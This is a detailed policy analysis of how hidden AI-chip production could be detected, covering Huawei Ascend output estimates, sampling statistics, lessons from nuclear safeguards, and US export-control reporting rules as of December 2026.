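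Huawei has also disclosed part of its 910C total. It links the chips into large systems called supernodes, and *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒* (李, 2026) reports that Huawei said in July 2026 that customers were using more than 750 of its 384-chip model. UDN's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* reports that the number had passed 1,000 by December. If every system is complete, they hold at least 384,000 910Cs. This minimum leaves out 910Cs in ordinary servers, and it covers more than one year's production, so it would not disprove Kessler's figure for 2025 alone.

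Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought Chinese memory could support in the whole year. Some of these chips may have come from stock or used leftover foreign memory, and the forecast assumed no smuggling. Patel and colleagues were probably right that memory was scarce but wrong about how soon the shortage would reduce output.

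The forecast of 1.5 million is still unconfirmed. To reach it, Huawei would have to ship about 928,000 chips in the second half, 62 percent more than in the first. Tom's Hardware expected full-scale shipments of a new model, the Ascend 950PR, to begin in the second half, so that is possible. But Huawei's expected revenue suggests a smaller total. In May, the company expected $12 billion for the year, which would pay for 1.3 million chips at the average 2025 price. It would pay for fewer at higher prices, and the price of the 950PR had reportedly risen by about 20 percent.

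Reports from late 2026 provide more evidence about demand than output. UDN's December report says that some recent buyers of another new model, the 950DT, would have to wait until the second half of 2027. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* relays a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of them. Huawei has also reduced the maximum size of a future supernode from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts in SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水：「它」規模縮水* (2026) interpret this as a sign that manufacturing capacity and memory are short. All this is consistent with Huawei being unable to meet demand, but that could be true whether it makes 1 million chips a year or 1.5 million.

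### Records that would settle the dispute

The most useful record would be the final test log from the plants that package Ascend chips, if it gave the serial number, model and date of every working chip. It would include chips with dies from either TSMC or SMIC, whatever the source of their memory.

To find out how much China can make for itself, the verifier would also need to know which foundry made each die. TSMC should be able to report how many it sold to Sophgo, and a stocktake at Huawei would show how many remain. SMIC's wafer records would account for the rest, but they may soon be incomplete. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated factories whose ownership is unclear, and Patel and colleagues think such plants could eventually produce more than SMIC.

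A smaller test may come in 2027, if Cambricon again publishes its annual sales. IDC put Cambricon's market share at 5 percent in the first half of 2026, or about 100,000 chips. If IDC's full-year count again matches Cambricon's own figure, the match would be a modest reason to trust IDC's count for Huawei.

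## How much hidden output partial checks can detect

A few hundred random checks can detect that 1 percent of a producer's chips are missing, but an outside estimate may not reveal that the producer made twice as many chips as it declared. Both results follow from fairly simple formulas and rest on assumptions that a producer can sometimes undermine.

### Random checks

Suppose an inspector picks serial numbers at random from a registry and asks to see each chip. If f is the share of listed chips that are missing and n is the number of checks, then:

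chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If a fraction f of the chips is missing, each check has a 1 − f chance of finding its chip in place, and the chance that all n checks do is (1 − f)^n. For example, if 1 percent of the chips are missing, the chance that 300 checks all find their chips is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip.

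The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips that is missing, so 300 checks work about as well for 1 million chips as for 100,000 if the same share is missing. But the concern in an agreement will usually be a fixed number of missing chips, which is a smaller share of a larger stock. If a small share f is missing, a 95 percent chance of detecting it takes about 3 ÷ f checks. Detecting that 5,000 chips are missing therefore takes about 600 checks if the registry lists 1 million chips, and about 12,000 if it lists all of the world's roughly 20 million.

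A registry sample misses output that nobody recorded, so inspectors also have to sample physical items, such as the dies in a scrap store. In the earlier factory example, where good dies made up two-fifths of the scrap, six random retests would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one good die. If the producer had set aside only enough dies for 5,000 chips, the store would hold about 10,500 good dies and 180,000 failed ones, and inspectors would need 53 retests for the same chance. This assumes that the good dies are still in the store and that the failed ones fail again.

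### When the operator influences the sample

The formula holds only if every chip has the same chance of selection. The table gives illustrative results for a producer with 1 million listed chips, of which 10,000 are missing. Inspectors make about 300 checks in each case.

| How the inspectors get their sample | Chance of finding a missing chip |
|---|---|
| At random from all the chips | 95% |
| The operator picks half of it | 78% |
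| The operator closes one of ten equal sites, which accounts for 9,000 of the missing chips | 28% |
| Inspectors check four whole racks of 72 chips, and the missing chips left a rack at a time | 4% |
| The operator picks all of it, or closes the only site with missing chips | 0% |

Inspectors can solve the rack problem themselves by spreading the same number of checks over more racks. If 9,000 of the missing chips belong to a closed site, inspectors can compensate by making about 2,700 checks at the other nine sites. If all the missing chips belong to the closed site, no number of checks at the other sites will find them.

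Inspectors should therefore report what they could not see along with what they found. After 300 successful checks at the nine open sites, they could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the 900,000 chips listed there were missing, but they could not draw any conclusion about the 100,000 chips listed at the closed site.

### Shavit's inspection numbers

Shavit worked out how many chips inspectors would have to sample to find one trace of a forbidden training run, given that each chip saves such traces only occasionally. The formula extends the one above (with r for the rate of saved traces, since f is already in use):

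s = [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q)] × (Tm ÷ T)

q = [H ÷ (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−r × Tm))

Here s is the number of chips to check in each inspection period, p is the desired chance of detection, and ln is the natural logarithm. Tm is the length of the inspection period and T the length of the training run, both in days. H is the number of operations the run needs, a is the number one chip can do in a day, C is the number of chips the developer owns, and r is the average number of traces a chip saves per day.

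The first part of q is the share of the developer's chips that were used in the run. The second part is the chance that a chip used in the run saved a trace during the period. If each chip saves one trace every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, that chance is 95 percent.

Shavit applied the formula to H100s, using those intervals and a 90 percent chance of detection. The last two rows are projections for models with a given number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

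| Training run | H100s needed to finish in a year | Checks a year if the developer owns 100,000 chips | Checks a year if it owns 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| PaLM | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280 billion parameters | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 4,030 | 60 | 6,020 |

Large violations are much easier to find because more chips carry the evidence. Inspectors need to check only 60 of 100,000 chips to detect a run that occupies about 4,000 of them for a year, which is close to the scale that Baker and colleagues worry about.

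Faster chips make a training run harder to catch because a run of the same size needs fewer of them. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take 232,000 checks a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, or about 464 if there were 20 million such chips.

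Developers could also pool their chips, so that each developer contributes only a small share to a forbidden run. Shavit proposes sampling all their chips as if they had one owner, which takes many more checks. Using fewer chips for longer helps a violator very little, because inspectors get more chances to sample each chip. In Shavit's calculations, this reduced the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, even when the run lasted 100 times as long.

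Mauricio Baker used a similar formula in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* to test whether inspections would remain affordable if chips became far more common. If the world had 2.5 billion chips, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 a year for a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation that needed 100,000 chips, and about 580,000 a year for one that needed 10,000. Baker estimates that nuclear inspectors examine roughly 140,000 items a year in their stocktakes.

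### Comparing a declaration with an estimate

An outside estimate can be wrong even when the producer is honest, so inspectors have to judge it differently. Let D be the declared output, X the true output and E the estimate. The simplest assumption is that the logarithm of E follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of X, with standard deviation σ. E is then as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor.

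A 90 percent interval on a bell curve extends 1.645 standard deviations either way. Epoch AI's usual interval extends a factor of about 1.5 either way, so:

σ = ln(1.5) ÷ 1.645 = about 0.25

If the verifier accepts a 5 percent chance of falsely accusing an honest producer, it should raise an alarm only when E is more than 1.5 times D, because E will be that high for an honest producer 5 percent of the time.

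The verifier also wants a 95 percent chance of catching a dishonest producer. True output must then be high enough that even an estimate 1.5 times too low still reaches the alarm level. The smallest such output is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 times the declared figure. In general:

smallest reliably detectable X ÷ D = e^((zα + zβ) × σ)

zα and zβ come from the bell curve. zα depends on the false-alarm rate and zβ on the detection chance, and both are 1.645 here. If the verifier accepted only a 1 percent false-alarm rate, zα would be 2.326 and the detectable ratio would rise from 2.25 to about 2.7. With zα still at 1.645, the ratio falls to 1.44 for a producer whose output outsiders can estimate to within a factor of 1.2, as with some of Nvidia's chips.

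A producer that declares 1 million chips but makes 1.5 million would therefore have an even chance of triggering an alarm. If it made 1.25 million, the chance would be 23 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the estimator's interval is the right width. Epoch AI's first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was 1.8 times the figure Amazon later announced, so this test would have raised a false alarm if Amazon had declared that figure.

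### Combining several estimates

Averaging the logarithms of several estimates reduces their error, provided the estimates do not all make the same mistake. Suppose there are k estimates, each with standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. One way to picture this is that a share ρ of each estimate's error variance comes from sources they all use, and the rest is its own. Averaging reduces only the part that is its own:

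variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ k]

With four independent estimates, ρ is zero and the variance falls to a quarter, so the standard deviation halves. The detectable ratio becomes the square root of 2.25, which is 1.5.

With a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates' errors, averaging reduces the variance only to 62.5 percent of its original value (0.5 + 0.125). The standard deviation falls to 79 percent, and the detectable ratio is 2.25^0.79, or about 1.9. Averaging never removes the shared error, so even an unlimited number of such estimates could not bring the ratio below about 1.8.

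The table gives the chance of an alarm in this illustrative model, always with a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

| True output ÷ declared output | One estimate | Four with correlation 0.5 | Four independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% |
| 1.25 | 23% | 31% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 67% | 95% |
| 1.9 | 83% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 2.25 | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for chip estimates. For Huawei it could well be higher, since several of the figures close to 800,000 may come from the same reports. A verifier would probably learn more from one estimate based on new records, such as memory deliveries, than from several more estimates by analysts who had read the same news.

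### How nuclear inspectors set the bar

Chip inspectors could use nuclear material accountancy as a model for deciding how large a gap should count as significant. Nuclear inspectors judge the gap in a material balance, known as material unaccounted for, against an amount large enough to matter and a required probability of detecting its loss.

The 8 kilograms of plutonium mentioned earlier are one of the IAEA's "significant quantities". According to Baker, another is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection. It also schedules inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so it can discover a diversion before the state finishes a weapon. Some critics argue that a weapon could be made with between an eighth and half of a significant quantity.

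The measurement problem resembles the one with estimates. If σ is now the standard deviation of the balance in kilograms, a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate has a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 3.29 × σ. At a plant that processes 1,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures its balance with a standard deviation of 10 kilograms, inspectors could reliably detect a loss of 33 kilograms or more, about four times the significant quantity. They could not rely on the balance alone, so seals, cameras and random measurements help.

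For chips, the closest equivalent to a significant quantity is the roughly 5,000 needed for large-scale use. In the earlier example of a factory with 10,000 finished wafers, each percentage point of yield equals 2,850 chips. If the verifier's independent measure of yield had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the smallest reliably detectable gap would be about 18,800 chips. To detect a gap of 5,000, the verifier would need to reduce that standard deviation to about half a percentage point.

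Timing also matters for chips. A forbidden project using 5,000 chips could finish in a few months, before an annual balance revealed the gap. Random checks through the year would give earlier warning.

Baker describes how nuclear inspectors also take quick, rough measurements of many containers to find large removals, and precise measurements of a random sample to find small amounts taken from each of many containers. In a chip factory, quick counts could reveal a missing carrier of wafers, while careful retests of scrap could reveal that a producer had slightly understated its yield on every wafer.

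The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines diversion under a comprehensive safeguards agreement to include removing material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to show that anyone used the material in a weapon. A chip agreement could likewise treat unexplained missing chips as a violation without requiring proof of what they computed.

### Five thousand chips or a national share

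The table compares the gaps each check could reliably reveal if a producer declared 1 million chips. It uses a 95 percent chance of detection for every check and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for the estimates.

| Check | Smallest detectable gap | Multiple of 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 600 random checks of listed chips, with full access | 5,000 | 1 |
| 300 random checks of listed chips, with full access | 10,000 | 2 |
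| Four independent estimates | 500,000 | 100 |
| Four estimates with correlation 0.5 | 900,000 | 180 |
| One estimate | 1.25 million | 250 |

Unlike the registry checks, the estimates can detect chips that nobody recorded. But an estimate this uncertain could reliably detect 5,000 hidden chips only if the producer had declared 4,000 or fewer.

Outside estimates are much more useful for tracking the balance between countries. Suppose a country's declared chips make up 10 percent of the world's computing power, but it really has 2.25 times as many. Its true share is 20 percent, and one estimate would have a 95 percent chance of revealing the difference. Four independent estimates could reveal a true share of about 14 percent. A hidden stock of 5,000 chips is only 0.025 percent of 20 million chips and would not noticeably change any major country's share.

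The same applies to Huawei. Suppose it declared 800,000 chips for 2025, or 5.3 percent of Nvidia's processing power by McGuire's calculation. A single estimate with the usual interval would reliably expose the declaration as false only if the true number were at least 1.8 million, or 12 percent of Nvidia's total. Such a test could show whether Huawei was catching up quickly with Nvidia, but not whether it had hidden enough chips for a secret training run.

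### What a refusal shows

Inspectors lose a measurement when a producer refuses them access, but the refusal is still evidence. The more often honest producers also refuse, the less a refusal should raise suspicion.

Imagine 1,000 producers, of which 10 percent cheat. Cheats refuse a visit 60 percent of the time and honest producers 30 percent of the time, perhaps to protect trade secrets. Of the 100 cheats, 60 refuse. Of the 900 honest producers, 270 refuse. Cheats therefore account for 60 of the 330 refusals, so a refusal raises suspicion from 10 percent to only about 18 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

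odds of cheating after a refusal = odds before × L

If a producer has a 10 percent chance of cheating (odds of 1 to 9), and a cheat is twice as likely to refuse as an honest producer, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to about 18 percent (odds of 2 to 9). For a refusal to raise it to 50 percent, a cheat would have to be nine times as likely to refuse.

Repeated refusals raise suspicion less than the formula suggests. The formula gives 47 percent after three refusals because it treats them as independent, but a company that refuses once to protect its manufacturing recipes will probably refuse again for the same reason.

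A refusal is stronger evidence of hidden output when an honest producer has little reason to refuse. If covering equipment and using neutral auditors protected trade secrets so well that only 3 percent of honest producers refused, the same refusal would raise the estimated probability of hidden output from 10 to 69 percent. Measures that make inspections more acceptable to honest companies can therefore make refusals stronger evidence.

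Other evidence can have a similar effect. If cheating producers make 2.25 times what they declare, an alarm from one estimate raises the probability that a producer is cheating from 10 to 68 percent, and a subsequent refusal raises it to 81 percent. If they make only 1.25 times what they declare, the alarm alone raises it to 34 percent. The 81 percent figure assumes that honest producers who set off a false alarm are no more likely to refuse than other honest producers.

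### Making refusal a breach

An agreement can avoid much of this uncertainty by making access an obligation. The verifier then only has to prove that it made a valid request and that the producer refused it. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a lack of co-operation as a procedural violation, and that verifiers could also presume it indicates a more serious one. Shavit likewise compares a developer that refuses verification to a company that refuses a financial audit.

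Nuclear safeguards already work partly this way. According to Baker, the IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council because it cannot verify that the state is complying, even without proof of diversion. It has done so after a state refused a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine ones. The *Safeguards Glossary* defines non-compliance as a violation of the state's obligations under its safeguards agreement, which is broad enough to cover such a refusal.

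Baker writes that the IAEA does not report every anomaly or failure to co-operate, and that it rarely requests special inspections because doing so amounts to a serious accusation. It did not carry one out after Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria. A chip agreement could include a fixed number of random visits every year, so that requesting a visit would not imply that inspectors suspected anything.

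The agreement would also need to allow for genuine obstacles, such as a chemical leak on the factory floor. Under the Additional Protocol, a state that cannot give access to a location must make every reasonable effort to satisfy inspectors at nearby locations or by other means. A chip producer could offer sealed production logs and an early date for a new visit. Without a deadline, however, it could keep offering substitutes until it had moved the evidence.

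Baker notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not specify penalties for non-compliance, and that the measures available to the IAEA, such as suspending assistance, are probably weak deterrents. Once the IAEA reports a state for non-compliance, other governments decide what to do. A chip agreement could instead attach a small automatic penalty to refusing inspectors access, such as assuming that a closed site made as many chips as it could. A producer under a production cap would then gain nothing by keeping inspectors out.

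### Acting on ambiguous findings

If 5 percent of honest producers set off false alarms, a verifier will regularly have to decide what to do about producers that may be innocent. In the imaginary group of 1,000 with 100 cheats that make 2.25 times what they declare, estimating each producer's output once would produce 95 correct alarms and 45 false ones. Punishing all 140 producers would be unfair, but inspecting them would be much cheaper than inspecting all 1,000. Baker compares this approach to pooled disease testing, in which a cheap test of many people shows who needs a more precise one.

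Baker and colleagues set out a series of increasingly forceful responses. The first is a request for clarification, ideally through a permanent commission of technical experts from all parties. Even false answers can be revealing. When the IAEA asked about a large purchase of the mineral barite, Syria said it was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

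If the answers do not settle the matter, the verifier can carry out more random checks or a complete stocktake at the suspicious site. The IAEA sometimes responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a facility's whole physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues point out that the cost of such investigations gives producers a reason to keep good records. At a chip factory, the verifier could move from 300 random checks to several thousand and retest the scrap.

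The verifier's next step is to ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows, such as permission for people to read confidential records that only automated systems had checked. In an emergency, the verifier could demand that some or all of a country's AI data centres shut down while it investigates. A shutdown would stop a violation in the declared data centres, but it could be very costly and would not affect hidden chips.

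Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter producers from committing many small violations that are each too ambiguous to prove. Suppose a producer makes 1.25 times what it declares every year, and each year's estimate has a 23 percent chance of raising an alarm. If the errors were independent from year to year, the chance of at least one alarm in five years would be 73 percent. It would probably be lower in practice, because using the same estimation method every year tends to repeat the same errors. An honest producer would have a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm over the same five years, so a single alarm should lead to questions and further checks, with penalties reserved for producers whose explanations fail.

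## What access regulators have and could obtain

All of these checks require access to records or sites, which a producer may have no duty to grant. The United States has the widest legal power over chip production because it can set conditions for foreign factories that use American technology. As of December 2026, its export rules on advanced chips provide some counts of sales and shipments, but they do not provide a production total or establish a programme of factory inspections.

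### The foundry rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule for foundries in January 2025, after TSMC's dies had reached Huawei through an intermediary. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) begins with a presumption. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or finer process, or transfers it to another company in the same country, BIS presumes that the chip is an advanced AI chip for data centres. The company then needs whatever licence such a chip would need. This applies even to a phone processor, unless the company can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

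- The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorised". BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Broadcom. Authorised designers are others based in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States, with no parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. They must agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside the embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.
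- One of 24 approved packaging companies makes the same attestation.

BIS estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. At 120 million per square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die has 24 billion transistors, which is below the limit. Two of these dies in one package have 48 billion, which is above it. A foundry that sells the dies for packaging elsewhere can't tell whether they will be packaged singly or together, so the rule relies on whoever packages them.

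Even a foundry may know little about the chips it makes. BIS found that contracts could forbid foundries from analysing a customer's design file, and that a chip's performance was hard to work out from the file anyway.

The rule is still in force, with changes. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline for designers from April to 31 December 2026. BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gave designers in countries that need a licence for advanced AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. It took effect on 19 November, while BIS collected comments. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers based in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

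### What the foundries report

The rule does produce some unit counts. Under BIS's *Reporting requirements for “front-end fabricators”* (2025), a foundry must report every quarter on each authorised designer it supplies. The report includes the names of the products, the number of controlled chips sold to that designer, and a form about the customer's background.

These reports leave out sales to approved designers, including the four large US designers that use most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, so they probably miss most of the AI chips that TSMC makes. Leaving out those sales is reasonable for catching shell companies, since BIS wanted to watch newer customers more closely, but it makes the reports a poor basis for counting production.

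The quarterly reports may also come to cover fewer designers. After the December deadline, a designer can be authorised only for 180 days after it applies for approval. Designers drop out of the reports once they are approved, and BIS expected the extra time before the deadline to result in about 20 more approved designers.

A reported quantity would be hard to use even if it covered every customer, because it counts sales and leaves out scrap and unsold stock. The reporting requirement also doesn't specify whether an "integrated circuit" is a die or a finished package. In the earlier factory example, the foundry might report 420,000 dies, although they became only 199,500 chips. Packaging companies attest to the number of transistors in a chip, but the rule doesn't require them to report how many chips they packaged, so BIS has no second count to compare with the foundry's.

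BIS could get more information from its existing system. The BIS rule lets it require reports from approved designers and packagers if they raise national security concerns. Applicants for approval must keep records that BIS can request in an investigation, and officials may decide to visit a site before approving the company. Such a visit would be meant to judge whether the applicant is trustworthy, not to count its wafers. If BIS also collected quantities for approved designers and finished packages, it would have most of a production ledger for TSMC's supply chain, although someone would still have to verify the entries.

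CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, which a former TSMC lawyer co-wrote, questions whether BIS has the capacity to enforce such rules. According to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS has since received a $44 million increase in enforcement funding for the 2026 financial year, and a request for another $215 million would more than double the enforcement team. But most of BIS's recent cases concern who received a product, and auditing factory output would require different skills.

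### The condition on H200 exports

One US rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), depends on a claim about production capacity. Under this rule, officials have considered applications to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case since 15 January 2026. Before then, they presumed that they would refuse. The summary of BIS's November rule lists no change to this policy.

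The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any US customer's order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. According to BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the agency, argued that sales under these conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

The exporter must also report how many chips of the model it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. The total computing power of the chips exported to China cannot exceed half that of the chips of the same model shipped to US customers, which means at most half as many chips if their specifications are the same.

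This gives BIS a unit count from an approved designer, but the count covers only one model's shipments to US customers. Suppose a company makes 1 million chips of that model, ships 600,000 to US customers and 250,000 to other countries, and keeps 150,000 in stock. It would report 600,000 and would be allowed to ship up to 300,000 to China. Treating the reported figure as total production would miss 40 percent of the chips.

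The limit also gives the exporter a reason to exaggerate the US figure, because every two chips it adds let it export one more to China. BIS could check the figure by asking a sample of US buyers how many chips they received.

Exports are easier to count. The relaxed policy covers only chips that leave from the United States, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before export. The laboratory checks the chips' performance, but it could also record the number of chips in each shipment at little extra cost.

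### Evidence that would test the claim

Determining whether exports reduced capacity for US customers is harder than counting the exports, because the verifier has to know what the factories would otherwise have made. BIS asks for "necessary supporting data" but doesn't list the production records an exporter must provide. It also says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certification by any methods it considers appropriate. The records in the table would be a reasonable basis for that check.

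| Evidence | Who could supply it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of orders, promised deliveries and actual deliveries | Nvidia and its US customers | Whether US orders arrived later than before |
| Stock count with packaging dates | Nvidia and the packaging plants | Whether the exported chips already existed |
| Wafer starts and packaging slots by customer and product | TSMC | Whether H200s took space that another chip would have used |
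| HBM deliveries and unfilled orders | Memory makers | Whether the exports used memory that other US designers wanted |

Chips that already exist are the easiest case. Selling the H200s that Nvidia reportedly had in stock at the end of 2025 would use no new capacity. A verifier could compare their serial numbers with the packaging plant's records to confirm when they were made.

New H200s would compete with other chips for packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). By Epoch AI's estimates, HBM was the scarcer of the two in late 2025. The certification refers to foundry capacity, but foundries don't make HBM.

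An H200 carries 141 gigabytes of HBM, so 100,000 of them use about as much as 49,000 B300s. If the memory makers could have supplied HBM for either chip, a US buyer might lose those B300s even though no foundry had changed its plans. The promise about delays covers only the exporter's products, so it would protect Nvidia's customers but not buyers of AMD's or Google's chips.

The promise is also easier to keep if the exporter quotes US customers longer delivery times from the start. The rule allows for "normal lead times", so a verifier should compare the lead times Nvidia now quotes with those it quoted before it began exporting.

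Nvidia can provide its own orders and stock records, but only TSMC knows whether another US designer asked for the same packaging slots and was refused. BIS would probably need TSMC's co-operation to settle a disputed claim. The condition may not have been tested much in practice yet, as Nvidia had reportedly delivered no H200s in China by May 2026.

### What data centres must disclose

The November 2026 rule also covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Total processing performance is BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI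 Chips Abroad* (2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing one customer's chips between connected sites. Operators that already exceeded the limit had 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain a licence. Licence applications could show BIS how much computing power Chinese companies rent, but not a site's total stock of chips. A data centre that has 100,000 H100s and rents 700 to Chinese companies remains below the limit, and this part of the rule gives BIS no count of the other 99,300.

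Under the rule, it is a warning sign if a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, and the exporter has to resolve it before proceeding, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight interpret the rule more strictly, as a presumption that the exporter knows about the restricted use. Under either interpretation, a data centre that refuses to answer may lose its supply of chips without BIS having to prove that the data centre broke any rule.

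Malaysia may soon collect something closer to a count of AI chips. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Inspectors could then check one figure against the other. With the overheads in the earlier satellite example, 10,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each would need about 17 megawatts when busy. If the site used only 5 megawatts, an inspector would have reason to ask whether the other chips were idle or had gone elsewhere.

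The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced. CSIS reported that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed most countries about 50,000 H100-equivalents each before companies there needed special status to get more. BIS would have had to keep a running total for each country. CSIS doubted that BIS could, partly because a company that had used up its own allowance might buy through another that hadn't.

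Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by early December. If it does, location checks could show how many exported chips are still responding. The checks would not cover chips that US buyers keep in the United States or chips from China's own supply chain.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request information from providers of general-purpose models, who have to document the computation and time they used for training. From those figures, the Commission could estimate how many chips a provider used to train one model, but not how many others it owned. For example, a run of 10^25 operations over 90 days would have used about 3,200 H100s if each performed 400 trillion operations a second. Separate EU energy-efficiency rules make larger data centres report their energy use. Regulators could use those reports to estimate the maximum number of chips a site could run, but not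 to identify the chips.

### The September 2026 accord and dialogue

President Trump and six technology companies, including Nvidia, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Its announced commitments do not include reporting chip output or inspecting chip factories, and TSMC is not a signatory. A company could ask an external auditor to count its chips, but that would be a separate decision.

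The US–China AI dialogue does not provide for chip declarations, inspections or access to production records, judging by what the two governments announced. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports a channel for discussing AI incidents and plans for further talks, which officials could use to negotiate access to those records.

### Why producers and governments might agree

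Companies have the strongest reason to accept checks when they would otherwise lose business. Approved designers can order advanced chips more easily, and an H200 exporter reports its US shipments in return for a chance to sell in China. Some companies may do more than the rules require. According to CSIS, TSMC had reportedly stopped shipping orders to packaging sites in China, even those run by approved companies.

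Penalties also give companies that depend on American technology good reason to take BIS's questions seriously. In February 2026, Applied Materials, a US maker of chipmaking equipment, and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed exports, according to Miller Chevalier. That was twice the value of the transactions and the most the law allowed.

Neither incentive works well on Huawei or SMIC. Chinese designers cannot become approved or authorised, so they would gain nothing under the foundry rule by reporting their output. China's government also has reason to worry about how the United States would use the figures, since estimates of Huawei's output already feature in US decisions on export controls. Declaring China's factories, yields and suppliers honestly would show the United States which imports to restrict next, and could help an enemy choose targets in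 a war.

Other governments may object that US rules reach into their territory. According to the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. That gives Malaysia, for example, a reason to collect chip records itself. It could then decide what to share with the US government, which might trust those records less.

A reciprocal deal would give China and the United States information that neither can get alone. But most American-designed AI chips are made in Taiwan, so China would be opening its own factories in return for access to Taiwanese ones. TSMC is unlikely to welcome inspectors from a country whose foundries compete with it. Beijing also claims Taiwan as part of China, so the two sides might disagree about who has the authority to admit inspectors. A neutral auditor could reduce the risk to trade secrets but would not settle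 that dispute.

The United States could ease export controls in return for production records. Trade negotiations with China already led BIS to suspend one rule in late 2025, according to Miller Chevalier. The rule had extended BIS restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. This leverage may not last, because the reach of US controls depends on American technological superiority, as CSIS points out. The controls would lose force if foreign factories no longer needed American tools.

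The table sets out the access that each verifier has or has announced as of December 2026.

| Verifier | Legal power | Data obtained | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, for foundries | Can require quarterly reports and grant or withdraw approved status | Chips sold to authorised designers, by product | Leaves out approved designers, including Nvidia |
| BIS, for H200 exports | Can refuse a licence and check the exporter's claims | US shipments of the model and laboratory tests of exports | No required set of foundry or memory records |
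| BIS, for foreign data centres | Can require a licence when rented computing power exceeds the limit | Customer checks and information in licence applications | No count of all the chips at a site |
| Malaysia's government | Has announced a disclosure requirement | Chip imports and power use, if it carries out the plan | Would cover only data centres in Malaysia |
| European Commission | Can request information from AI model providers | Computation and training time for each model | No count of the provider's chips |
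| Financial regulators | Can require listed companies to publish audited accounts | Revenue and the value of stock | Few unit counts, and little from unlisted companies such as Huawei |
| External auditors under the White House accord | None, since the accord is voluntary | No chip data among the announced commitments | No duty to report output or admit factory inspectors |
| The United States and China, through their AI dialogue | No inspection rights announced | No chip data among the announced terms | No access to each other's production records |
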